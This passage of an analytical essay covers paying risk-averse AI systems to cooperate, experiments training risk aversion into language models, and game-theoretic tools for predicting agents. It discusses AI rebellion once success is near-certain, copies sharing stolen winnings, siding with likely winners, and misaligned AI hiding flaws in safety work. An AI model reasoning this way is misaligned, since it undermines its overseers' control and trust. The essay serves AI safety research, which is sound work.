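Multiplying by n gives the group's total value for the gamble, the same value a single CARA agent with coefficient α/n would assign to it. Together, 10,000 copies with α = 0.01 therefore act like one agent with α = 0.000001. They value a 50% chance of $2,000 at $999.50, only 50 cents below its expected value.

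| Attitude of the 10,000 copies | Payment that beats a 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|
| Each cares about the group's total | $394 for the whole group |
| Each cares only about its own money, without sharing | $394 for each copy |
| Each cares only about its own money, with efficient sharing | $3.94 million for the group, or $394 for each copy |

These figures assume a 51% chance that humans pay every copy and a 49% chance that they pay none. Paying every copy is enough in all three cases, but a developer that paid only one copy, expecting the others to care about it, could be badly wrong.

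Sharing has a greater effect on smaller crimes. A single copy values a 50% chance of $1 million at about $69, while the syndicate values it at about $380,000. The syndicate would also bargain much better. It would get about $443,000 when dividing $1 million with a risk-neutral player, while a single copy would get $921.

Sharing can also stop CARA agents from staying cautious across many gambles. Suppose each of the 10,000 copies can choose between a sure $40 and an independent 50% chance of $100. If the copies care about the group's total, they all take the $40. If they care only about their own money but split their winnings equally, they all gamble, because each is then almost certain to get close to $50.

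A syndicate of AI copies that agree to share their winnings needs a way to enforce the agreement, since a copy that wins $100 would do better to keep the money. Restricting transfers between AIs would make sharing harder, and so would vetting AIs' spending, which Thornley and MacAskill recommend.

### Training caution at low stakes

Developers commonly train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that this training increases risk aversion. But the proposal requires a particular form of risk aversion, which must also hold at stakes far higher than any that developers can offer in training.

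Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. In each test, a "cooperate" option offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and a "rebel" option had the higher average payoff. They compared four methods:

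- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, raised the rate of cooperation from 2% to about 70%.
- Tie training, which adds questions whose best options are equally good, also reached about 70%.
- Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%.
- Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, reached 39%.

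The effect also appeared in other Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Caution carried over to far larger prizes, but a model that still chooses the risky option about 30% of the time is not a reliable safeguard.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a cautious character to a model instead of showing it sample choices. They wrote twelve "constitutions", lists of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the CARA formula with α = 0.01. One copy of the model had the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, without the constitution, answered 960 everyday questions about risky decisions, and training moved its answers towards what the first copy would have written. None of the questions used the format of the later tests.

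The table gives the average cooperation rate at medium, high and astronomical stakes. For character training, it shows results for the most successful of the twelve constitutions, and the prompt column uses the same constitution. The last column shows the best of three methods that trained directly on low-stakes gambles in the test's format.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in prompt | Character training | Training on gambles |
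|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% |

Character training worked well on both Gemma models and poorly on the Qwen models. On all four models, statements about what the model is like worked better than step-by-step procedures. Extra worked examples usually did not help.

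The Qwen results were much better when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the decision. They hid the choice inside a larger task, asked the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical odds with words, or asked it to divide a budget. The best Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average across these four formats, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on gambles. The improvement may partly come from the instructions, because the standard test told models to think briefly and return only a label, while the new formats had no such limit.

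Despite its 91% score, the character-trained Gemma-4-31B failed a further test. It refused all 64 favourable gambles that an agent with α = 0.01 should have accepted, and it put nothing into the risky option in any budget question. The same model accepted all 64 gambles when it had the constitution in its prompt, so training had replaced a specific degree of risk aversion with a general refusal to gamble. The proposal needs to avoid such extreme caution, which could make an agent prefer a small, safe theft to a larger but less certain payment.

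Training also made the models less patient. When asked to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, Qwen3.8-27B chose the immediate reward 33% of the time before training and between 68% and 78% afterwards, depending on the constitution. The training method probably caused some of this change, since training on an unrelated constitution about looking after a mineral collection raised the figure to 53%. Measures of power-seeking changed only modestly, and general ability hardly changed.

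These experiments used hypothetical money and models of up to 31 billion parameters. They do not test how an AI with hidden goals would behave if it had a real opportunity to seize resources. They also do not show that the trained models maximise expected utility, because a model can choose the CARA option in a list of gambles and still violate independence elsewhere.

Thornley and MacAskill also suggest paying AIs real money during ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving out discounting, each payment P would satisfy

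u(A + P) − u(A) = β × reward

where A is the AI's wealth so far and β is a positive constant. An action that raises the average reward then also raises expected utility by the target function. This teaches nothing about risk if the total reward can take only two values, as in a simple right-or-wrong task, because any agent that prefers more money would maximise its chance of the higher payment. Penalties for long answers would create more possible totals, and trainers could also let the AI bet on its own success. Even then, the AI might learn to do its tasks well without coming to value the payments.

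### Threats and rival offers

If a developer can steer an AI with a few hundred dollars, other people or AIs might be able to do the same. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. If the AI thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, the outsider cannot outbid the developer even by offering the whole universe. Developers can build a record of keeping promises, and an AI that receives an outside offer has to consider that the offer might be a test.

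The same calculation works against a developer that the AI trusts less than a rival. If the AI thinks the rival has a 60% chance of winning a conflict and paying it $500, a developer that it thinks has a 51% chance of paying cannot outbid the rival. Risk-averse AIs would therefore tend to side with whoever seemed most likely to win and keep their promises, and a change in those expectations could make many of them switch sides at once.

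Threats are harder to deal with, because CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. With α = 0.01, a loss of $1,000 from a starting wealth of zero has a utility of about −22,000. To avoid that loss, the agent would pass up a sure gain of $394 even if it thought the chance that the threat was real was only about 1 in 22,000. A risk-neutral agent would do so only if it put the chance above 28%.

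An AI with no debts and nothing to lose might be immune to financial threats, but one that cares about events in the world could still be threatened with outcomes it wants to avoid. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such an AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. They argue that payments help because the AI can use them to reduce the harm, and they advise against combining constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a goal such as unrestricted welfare maximisation.

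### Rebellion at a safer moment

A cautious AI might cooperate only until a rebellion was almost certain to succeed. An AI with α = 0.01 and a guaranteed income worth $800 already has a utility of about 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. A sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method would not restrain such an AI, but they expect less powerful ones to come first. Developers could pay these weaker AIs to reveal hidden goals, find security weaknesses and help align their successors. The delay is valuable only if people use it for such work. A risk-neutral AI that rebelled early and failed would give a much clearer warning than a risk-averse one that quietly accepted a wage, but its rebellion might succeed.

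### Work that is hard to judge

Payment encourages good work only if the buyer can recognise it. If a misaligned AI writes a safety plan that looks sound but contains a hidden flaw, it may receive the full payment and improve its chances of a later rebellion. This is a particular problem for AI safety research, one of the main things Thornley and MacAskill want to buy.

Proposals include paying the AI years later, when people can judge its work better, auditing parts of the work in depth, and having another AI criticise it. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, the $394 payment becomes about $633 after five years. Delayed payment would be more expensive with a less patient AI, but not prohibitively so at this level of risk aversion, since even an AI that discounted the future at 50% a year would need only about $3,000.

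The quality of the later judgement matters more. The AI will prefer good work only if it thinks being paid for it is more likely than benefiting from bad work, either through payment or through a successful rebellion. Suppose bad work has a 60% chance of passing inspection, and the AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully if the work fails. The AI then has an 80% chance of benefiting from bad work, so even a very large payment is sure to be enough only if the AI is more than 80% confident of being paid for good work.

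## What can be predicted when the agents' objectives are unknown?

Unlike developers who train an agent to have a particular utility function, people who deal with other companies' agents usually don't know even roughly what those agents should value. They can still rule out some actions by assuming only that an agent prefers better outcomes to worse ones. If they can run the agents against each other, they can also measure how well each one does and estimate which will spread. They can do this without a theory of the agents' objectives, but they need a rule for comparing results, and they nearly always use the average.

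### Actions that are always worse

One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a better result whatever the others do. Suppose a player has four actions:

| Action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $5 | $0 |
| Bottom | $0 | $5 |
| Safe | $2 | $2 |
| Waste | $1 | $1 |

Safe strictly dominates Waste, so almost any agent that wants money will avoid Waste. No single action dominates Safe, but a coin toss between Top and Bottom pays $2.50 on average in both columns. A player that maximises expected money will therefore never choose Safe, whatever it believes about the opponent.

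Other agents might choose Safe. If left and right are equally likely, an agent with square-root utility gets an expected utility of 1.41 from Safe and 1.12 from Top or Bottom, so it chooses Safe. An agent that values every dollar equally but applies the weighting function w(p) = p² values a 50% chance of $5 at only $1.25, so it also chooses Safe. An analyst who doesn't know the agent's objective can rule out Waste but not Safe.

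Ruling out dominated actions also requires an assumption about risk. The agent that turned down a free lottery ticket because of its variance would turn it down even if it always paid at least $1, so this agent can choose a strictly dominated action in some games. The analyst must also know which outcomes the agent prefers. In the collective-risk games with no risk of loss, a player ended up with more money by giving nothing, whatever the others did, but most of the models still gave when the prompt did not state a cash goal.

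### Rationalisability

An action is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players, and that belief gives weight only to actions that are themselves best replies to some belief, and so on. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and David Pearce developed the concept independently. As *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009) explains, the rationalisable actions are exactly those that players can choose when it is common knowledge that all of them are rational. Equilibrium in beliefs also requires the players to agree about what each of them will do.

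In a two-player game between expected-utility maximisers, an analyst can find the rationalisable actions by repeatedly deleting actions that a pure action or a mixture strictly dominates. The analyst needs a different procedure for players who do not maximise expected utility. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) shows this with the following game, where the row player's utility comes first in each cell.

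| Row player \ Column player | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| u | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| m | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| d | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

Mixtures of u and c strictly dominate both m and d. Without d, the column player always does better with left, and the row player then chooses u. Expected utility therefore predicts a single outcome, u and left.

Now suppose both players are cautious about unknown probabilities and maximise their lowest expected utility. Actions c and d each guarantee the row player 1, while u and m guarantee it nothing, so d is now a possible best reply if the row player has no idea what the column player will do. The column player may therefore choose right, and six of the eight outcomes remain possible. If both players instead minimise their greatest possible regret, m becomes a possible choice but d does not, and the prediction is again u and left.

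The case for d is weak, because c is never worse. The row player could also guarantee itself an expected payoff of 2.14 by choosing u with probability 2/7 and c otherwise. So d remains possible only if the row player doesn't randomise to protect itself.

An analyst who knows how expected-utility maximisers rank the outcomes, but not their attitude to risk, can still make a cautious prediction. According to Weinstein's *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, the set of rationalisable actions grows as players become more risk-averse, up to a maximum, and shrinks as they become more risk-seeking. The analyst can predict that players will choose from the maximum set. *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2019) provides an elimination procedure for players whose degrees of belief need not add up to one.

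These methods often rule out nothing. In matching pennies and the game with stakes of $4 and $1, every action is a best reply to some belief. More precise predictions require data about how the agents play.

### Measuring a game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis treats each trained agent as a single strategy, however complicated its behaviour. The game is then a choice of which agent to use. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method, which has five main steps:

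1. Choose the agents to compare.
2. Run each combination of agents many times, usually in a simulator.
3. Enter the average payoffs in a table.
4. Analyse the table as an ordinary game.
5. Look for new agents that would do well against the solution, add them to the table and repeat.

In one of their examples, three bidders compete in three auctions in a row. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings. The bidders are interchangeable, so only 10 of the 27 combinations of bids need separate simulations. Over 10,000 runs of each, bidding 70% does worse than bidding 50%, whatever the other two bid. Once 70% is eliminated, bidding 30% always does better than bidding 50%, so the only equilibrium is for all three to bid 30%.

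One of those comparisons is very close. Against two rivals that bid 50%, bidding 30% earns 36.9 and bidding 50% earns 36.8. If sampling error had reversed this difference, the table would have had a second equilibrium, in which everyone bids 50%.

"Worse" also has a weaker meaning here than in the game with Safe and Waste. Each entry is an average over auctions in which the items had different values to the bidders. Bidding 70% is worse on average against every pair of rivals, but not necessarily in every auction, so a bidder that dislikes risk might still prefer it.

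### A two-agent example

Suppose many companies negotiate in pairs, and each can use an agent called Firm or one called Flexible. After many trial negotiations, an analyst has this table of average payoffs to a company:

| Own agent | Other side uses Firm | Other side uses Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 6 |
| Flexible | 3 | 5 |

A company does best by using Firm against Flexible and Flexible against Firm. If a fraction x of companies use Firm, they earn 6 − 5x on average, and companies using Flexible earn 5 − 2x. The population is in equilibrium at x = 1/3, where both groups earn about 4.33, and no company has to randomise.

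Suppose that payoffs have a standard deviation of 5 across negotiations and that each entry averages 100 independent results. Each entry then has a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two entries has a standard error of about 0.71. Firm's true advantage against Flexible is only 1, so about 8% of such experiments would show no advantage. In those cases, the analyst would nearly always conclude that Flexible dominates Firm and that every company should use Flexible.

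Smaller errors also change the prediction. If the estimated advantage is one standard error too low or too high, and the other estimates are correct, the predicted share of Firm is 13% or 46%, respectively, instead of 33%. With 1,000 results per entry, the chance that the estimates reverse the advantage falls to a few in a million.

Payoff tables for language models can have similarly small margins. Tewolde and colleagues built tables for games in which each player chooses a language model to play for it. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), players choose among six versions of a language-model pricing agent, with payoffs averaged over 40 runs. With one pair of versions, each player earns 0.31, close to the monopoly payoff of 0.34 and well above the competitive payoff of 0.22. Neither player can gain by switching to another version in the table, but one would lose only 0.01 by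 switching to its next-best version, so a small error in the payoffs could remove this equilibrium.

### Replicator dynamics

An equilibrium does not show how a population reaches it. Replicator dynamics models a large population in which successful types spread. If xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

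In the negotiation example, Firm's share, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 3x). It rises when below one-third and falls when above, so the population approaches the equilibrium from any mixture of the two agents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the same equation to three types of agent built on the language model Kimi-K2. In one game, a single type came to dominate from most starting mixtures.

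Replicator dynamics do not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, with one population for each player, the strategy shares circle around the equilibrium of one-half without getting closer to it. A population can also stay at a point that is not an equilibrium. If every company uses Flexible, they all keep using it because there is no company using Firm to copy, even though a company that switched to Firm would earn more.

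### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced to compare game-playing agents, adds rare mutations. As in the calculations by Huynh and colleagues, each new agent either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. If the new agent earns d more than the old one, it takes over a population of m members with probability

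(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

where α is the strength of selection. If d is zero, the probability is 1/m. These probabilities determine how much time the population spends with each agent in the long run, and α-Rank ranks the agents by that time.

Wellman and colleagues describe a test with 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. The top-ranked version was saved after 99.4% of training and had a weight of 0.39. A version saved at 86.4% ranked fifth, above several that had trained for longer.

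The ranking can differ greatly from a Nash equilibrium. The single-population version of α-Rank compares two agents by their payoffs against each other. In the negotiation example, when Firm meets Flexible, Firm gets 6 and Flexible gets 3, so d = 3. With α = 0.1 and m = 50, one Firm agent takes over a Flexible population 26% of the time, while one Flexible agent takes over a Firm population about once in 9 million attempts. Firm therefore gets almost all the weight, although its share in the population equilibrium is one-third. This version of α-Rank ignores the payoff of 1 that Firm agents get against each other.

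α-Rank can also include agents that no equilibrium uses. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) gives a game with three strategies in which α-Rank gives weight to all of them, but every Nash equilibrium uses only two. A search that starts with those two and adds only best replies to their equilibrium never finds the third.

### Sink equilibria

Sink equilibria describe play that keeps cycling. They are defined on a graph with a point for every combination of pure actions. An arrow goes from one combination to another if they differ only in one player's action and that player prefers the second. A sink equilibrium is a set of points that no arrow leaves and in which every point can be reached from every other by following arrows. If the set has only one point, that point is a pure Nash equilibrium.

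Every finite game has a sink equilibrium, including the game with stakes of $4 and $1. In that game, the arrows follow the cycle of best replies through all four outcomes. When the outcomes are certain, the arrows depend only on which of two outcomes a player prefers. The sink equilibrium is therefore the same whether the row player maximises expected money or dislikes mixing, even though a Nash equilibrium exists only in the first case. But it contains all four outcomes, so it rules none of them out.

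A sink equilibrium can be more specific in larger games. In Shapley's game, two players have three actions each. In six of the nine outcomes, one player wins 1 and the other gets nothing. In the other three, both get nothing. Whenever one player wins, the other can switch and win instead, which creates a cycle through the six outcomes. The sink equilibrium contains only those six, whereas in the Nash equilibrium both players choose all three actions equally often, so both get nothing one-third of the time.

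Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, examined whether replicator dynamics also leads to sink equilibria. In Shapley's game it does, because the cycle attracts nearby play. More generally, every attractor (a smallest set that draws in all nearby play) contains at least one sink equilibrium, but they disproved the conjecture that each contains exactly one. Each arrow represents a change by only one player, whereas populations all change gradually together. This can carry play out of one sink equilibrium and into another, so the two belong to a single attractor.

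### Evolutionary tournaments of language models

In Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, language models competed with classic strategies in seven repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other, and the number of copies of each type then changed in proportion to

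(average score per move / average for all types)²

with rounding to whole numbers. Each tournament had five such phases.

The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. With these payoffs, permanent cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of the match ending after each round is at most 50%.

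| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | Final copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

Gemini responded to the shorter matches as theory predicts, and GPT-4o mini did not. At 75%, the only other survivor was a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. At 10%, a simple program that guessed its opponent's strategy and played the best reply did best, growing from two copies to seven.

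The population did not change at 25%, but this does not show that the types were equally successful. A type with two copies gains a third only if its score is about 12% above average, and loses one only if its score is about 13% below. Rounding after every phase removes smaller advantages, so they never accumulate. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used a larger population and 100 runs for each setting. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or collective, and then turn them into code. Each of 512 simulated users had one of these strategies. Users compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others and were more likely to copy the model and instruction of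 someone who earned more.

The table shows the results after about 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: selfish users | Welfare | Groups of 64: selfish users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

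A group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them. This is much less likely in a group of 64. The strength of selection affected the exact figures, but larger groups still had a greater risk of poor results.

### When selection is averse to risk

None of these methods assumes that the agents maximise expected utility. But the agents that spread are usually those with the highest average payoffs, so whoever selects or copies them is choosing by expected value. Willis and colleagues note that averaging over more games removes the effect of luck and favours strategies with a high average payoff against random opponents.

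A cautious selector would produce a different mix of agents from the same negotiations. Suppose companies judge an agent by its average payoff minus 0.1 times the variance. Firm's payoff depends more on the opponent, averaging 1 against Firm and 6 against Flexible, while Flexible averages 3 against Firm and 5 against Flexible. The equilibrium share of Firm therefore falls from 33% to about 22%. To calculate this, an analyst needs the spread of the results as well as their averages.

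Selection can favour risk-averse agents even if nobody intends it. Suppose that in each generation, one type of agent is equally likely to double in number or shrink to 40% of its previous number, while another type always grows by 10%. The risky type grows by 20% on average. If each copy's outcome is independent, the risky type takes over a large population. If all copies succeed or fail together, one good and one bad generation leave the risky type with 80% of its original number, and the safer type outgrows it in the long run. Copies of one AI model may often fail together because they share the same weaknesses.

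Bankruptcy can also make bad luck matter more than the average outcome. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 per answer. Bankrupt agents were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of those used by the five most profitable agents.

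In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent that was right 80% of the time would break even on average, but three mistakes at the start would bankrupt it. An agent that earned zero every round would have the same average earnings and never go bankrupt. The experiment did not compare agents with equal average earnings, so it did not measure how strongly bankruptcy penalises risk.

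Selection can change behaviour that a market does not charge for. In a market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another market, agents paid for every token they produced but not for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because shorter answers were usually less accurate, so selecting for low cost also selected for wrong answers. The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

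### From one population to the next

The agents' prompts and accuracy changed over the course of these markets, so a table made from the first agents would not have described the last ones. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single original agent.

New models can also change the outcome. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift grew from two copies to six against older language models but stayed at two against newer ones. The newer Gemini averaged 37.7 per match against this strategy, up from 29.3 for the older version, mostly because the newer Gemini cooperated more.

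The existing agents may do better or worse simply because the population has changed. In Huynh and colleagues' calculations, the winning model depended on population size and could change when they removed a candidate. Adding an agent can also overturn a finding of dominance, because the agent that always did worse than another may do better than it against the new agent.

Checking whether a new agent threatens an equilibrium takes less work than measuring every payoff in a new table. In the negotiation example, the analyst can run the new agent against a population that is one-third Firm and two-thirds Flexible. If it earns more than 4.33 on average, companies that care about average payoffs have a reason to adopt it, and the analyst then needs to measure how it does against copies of itself.
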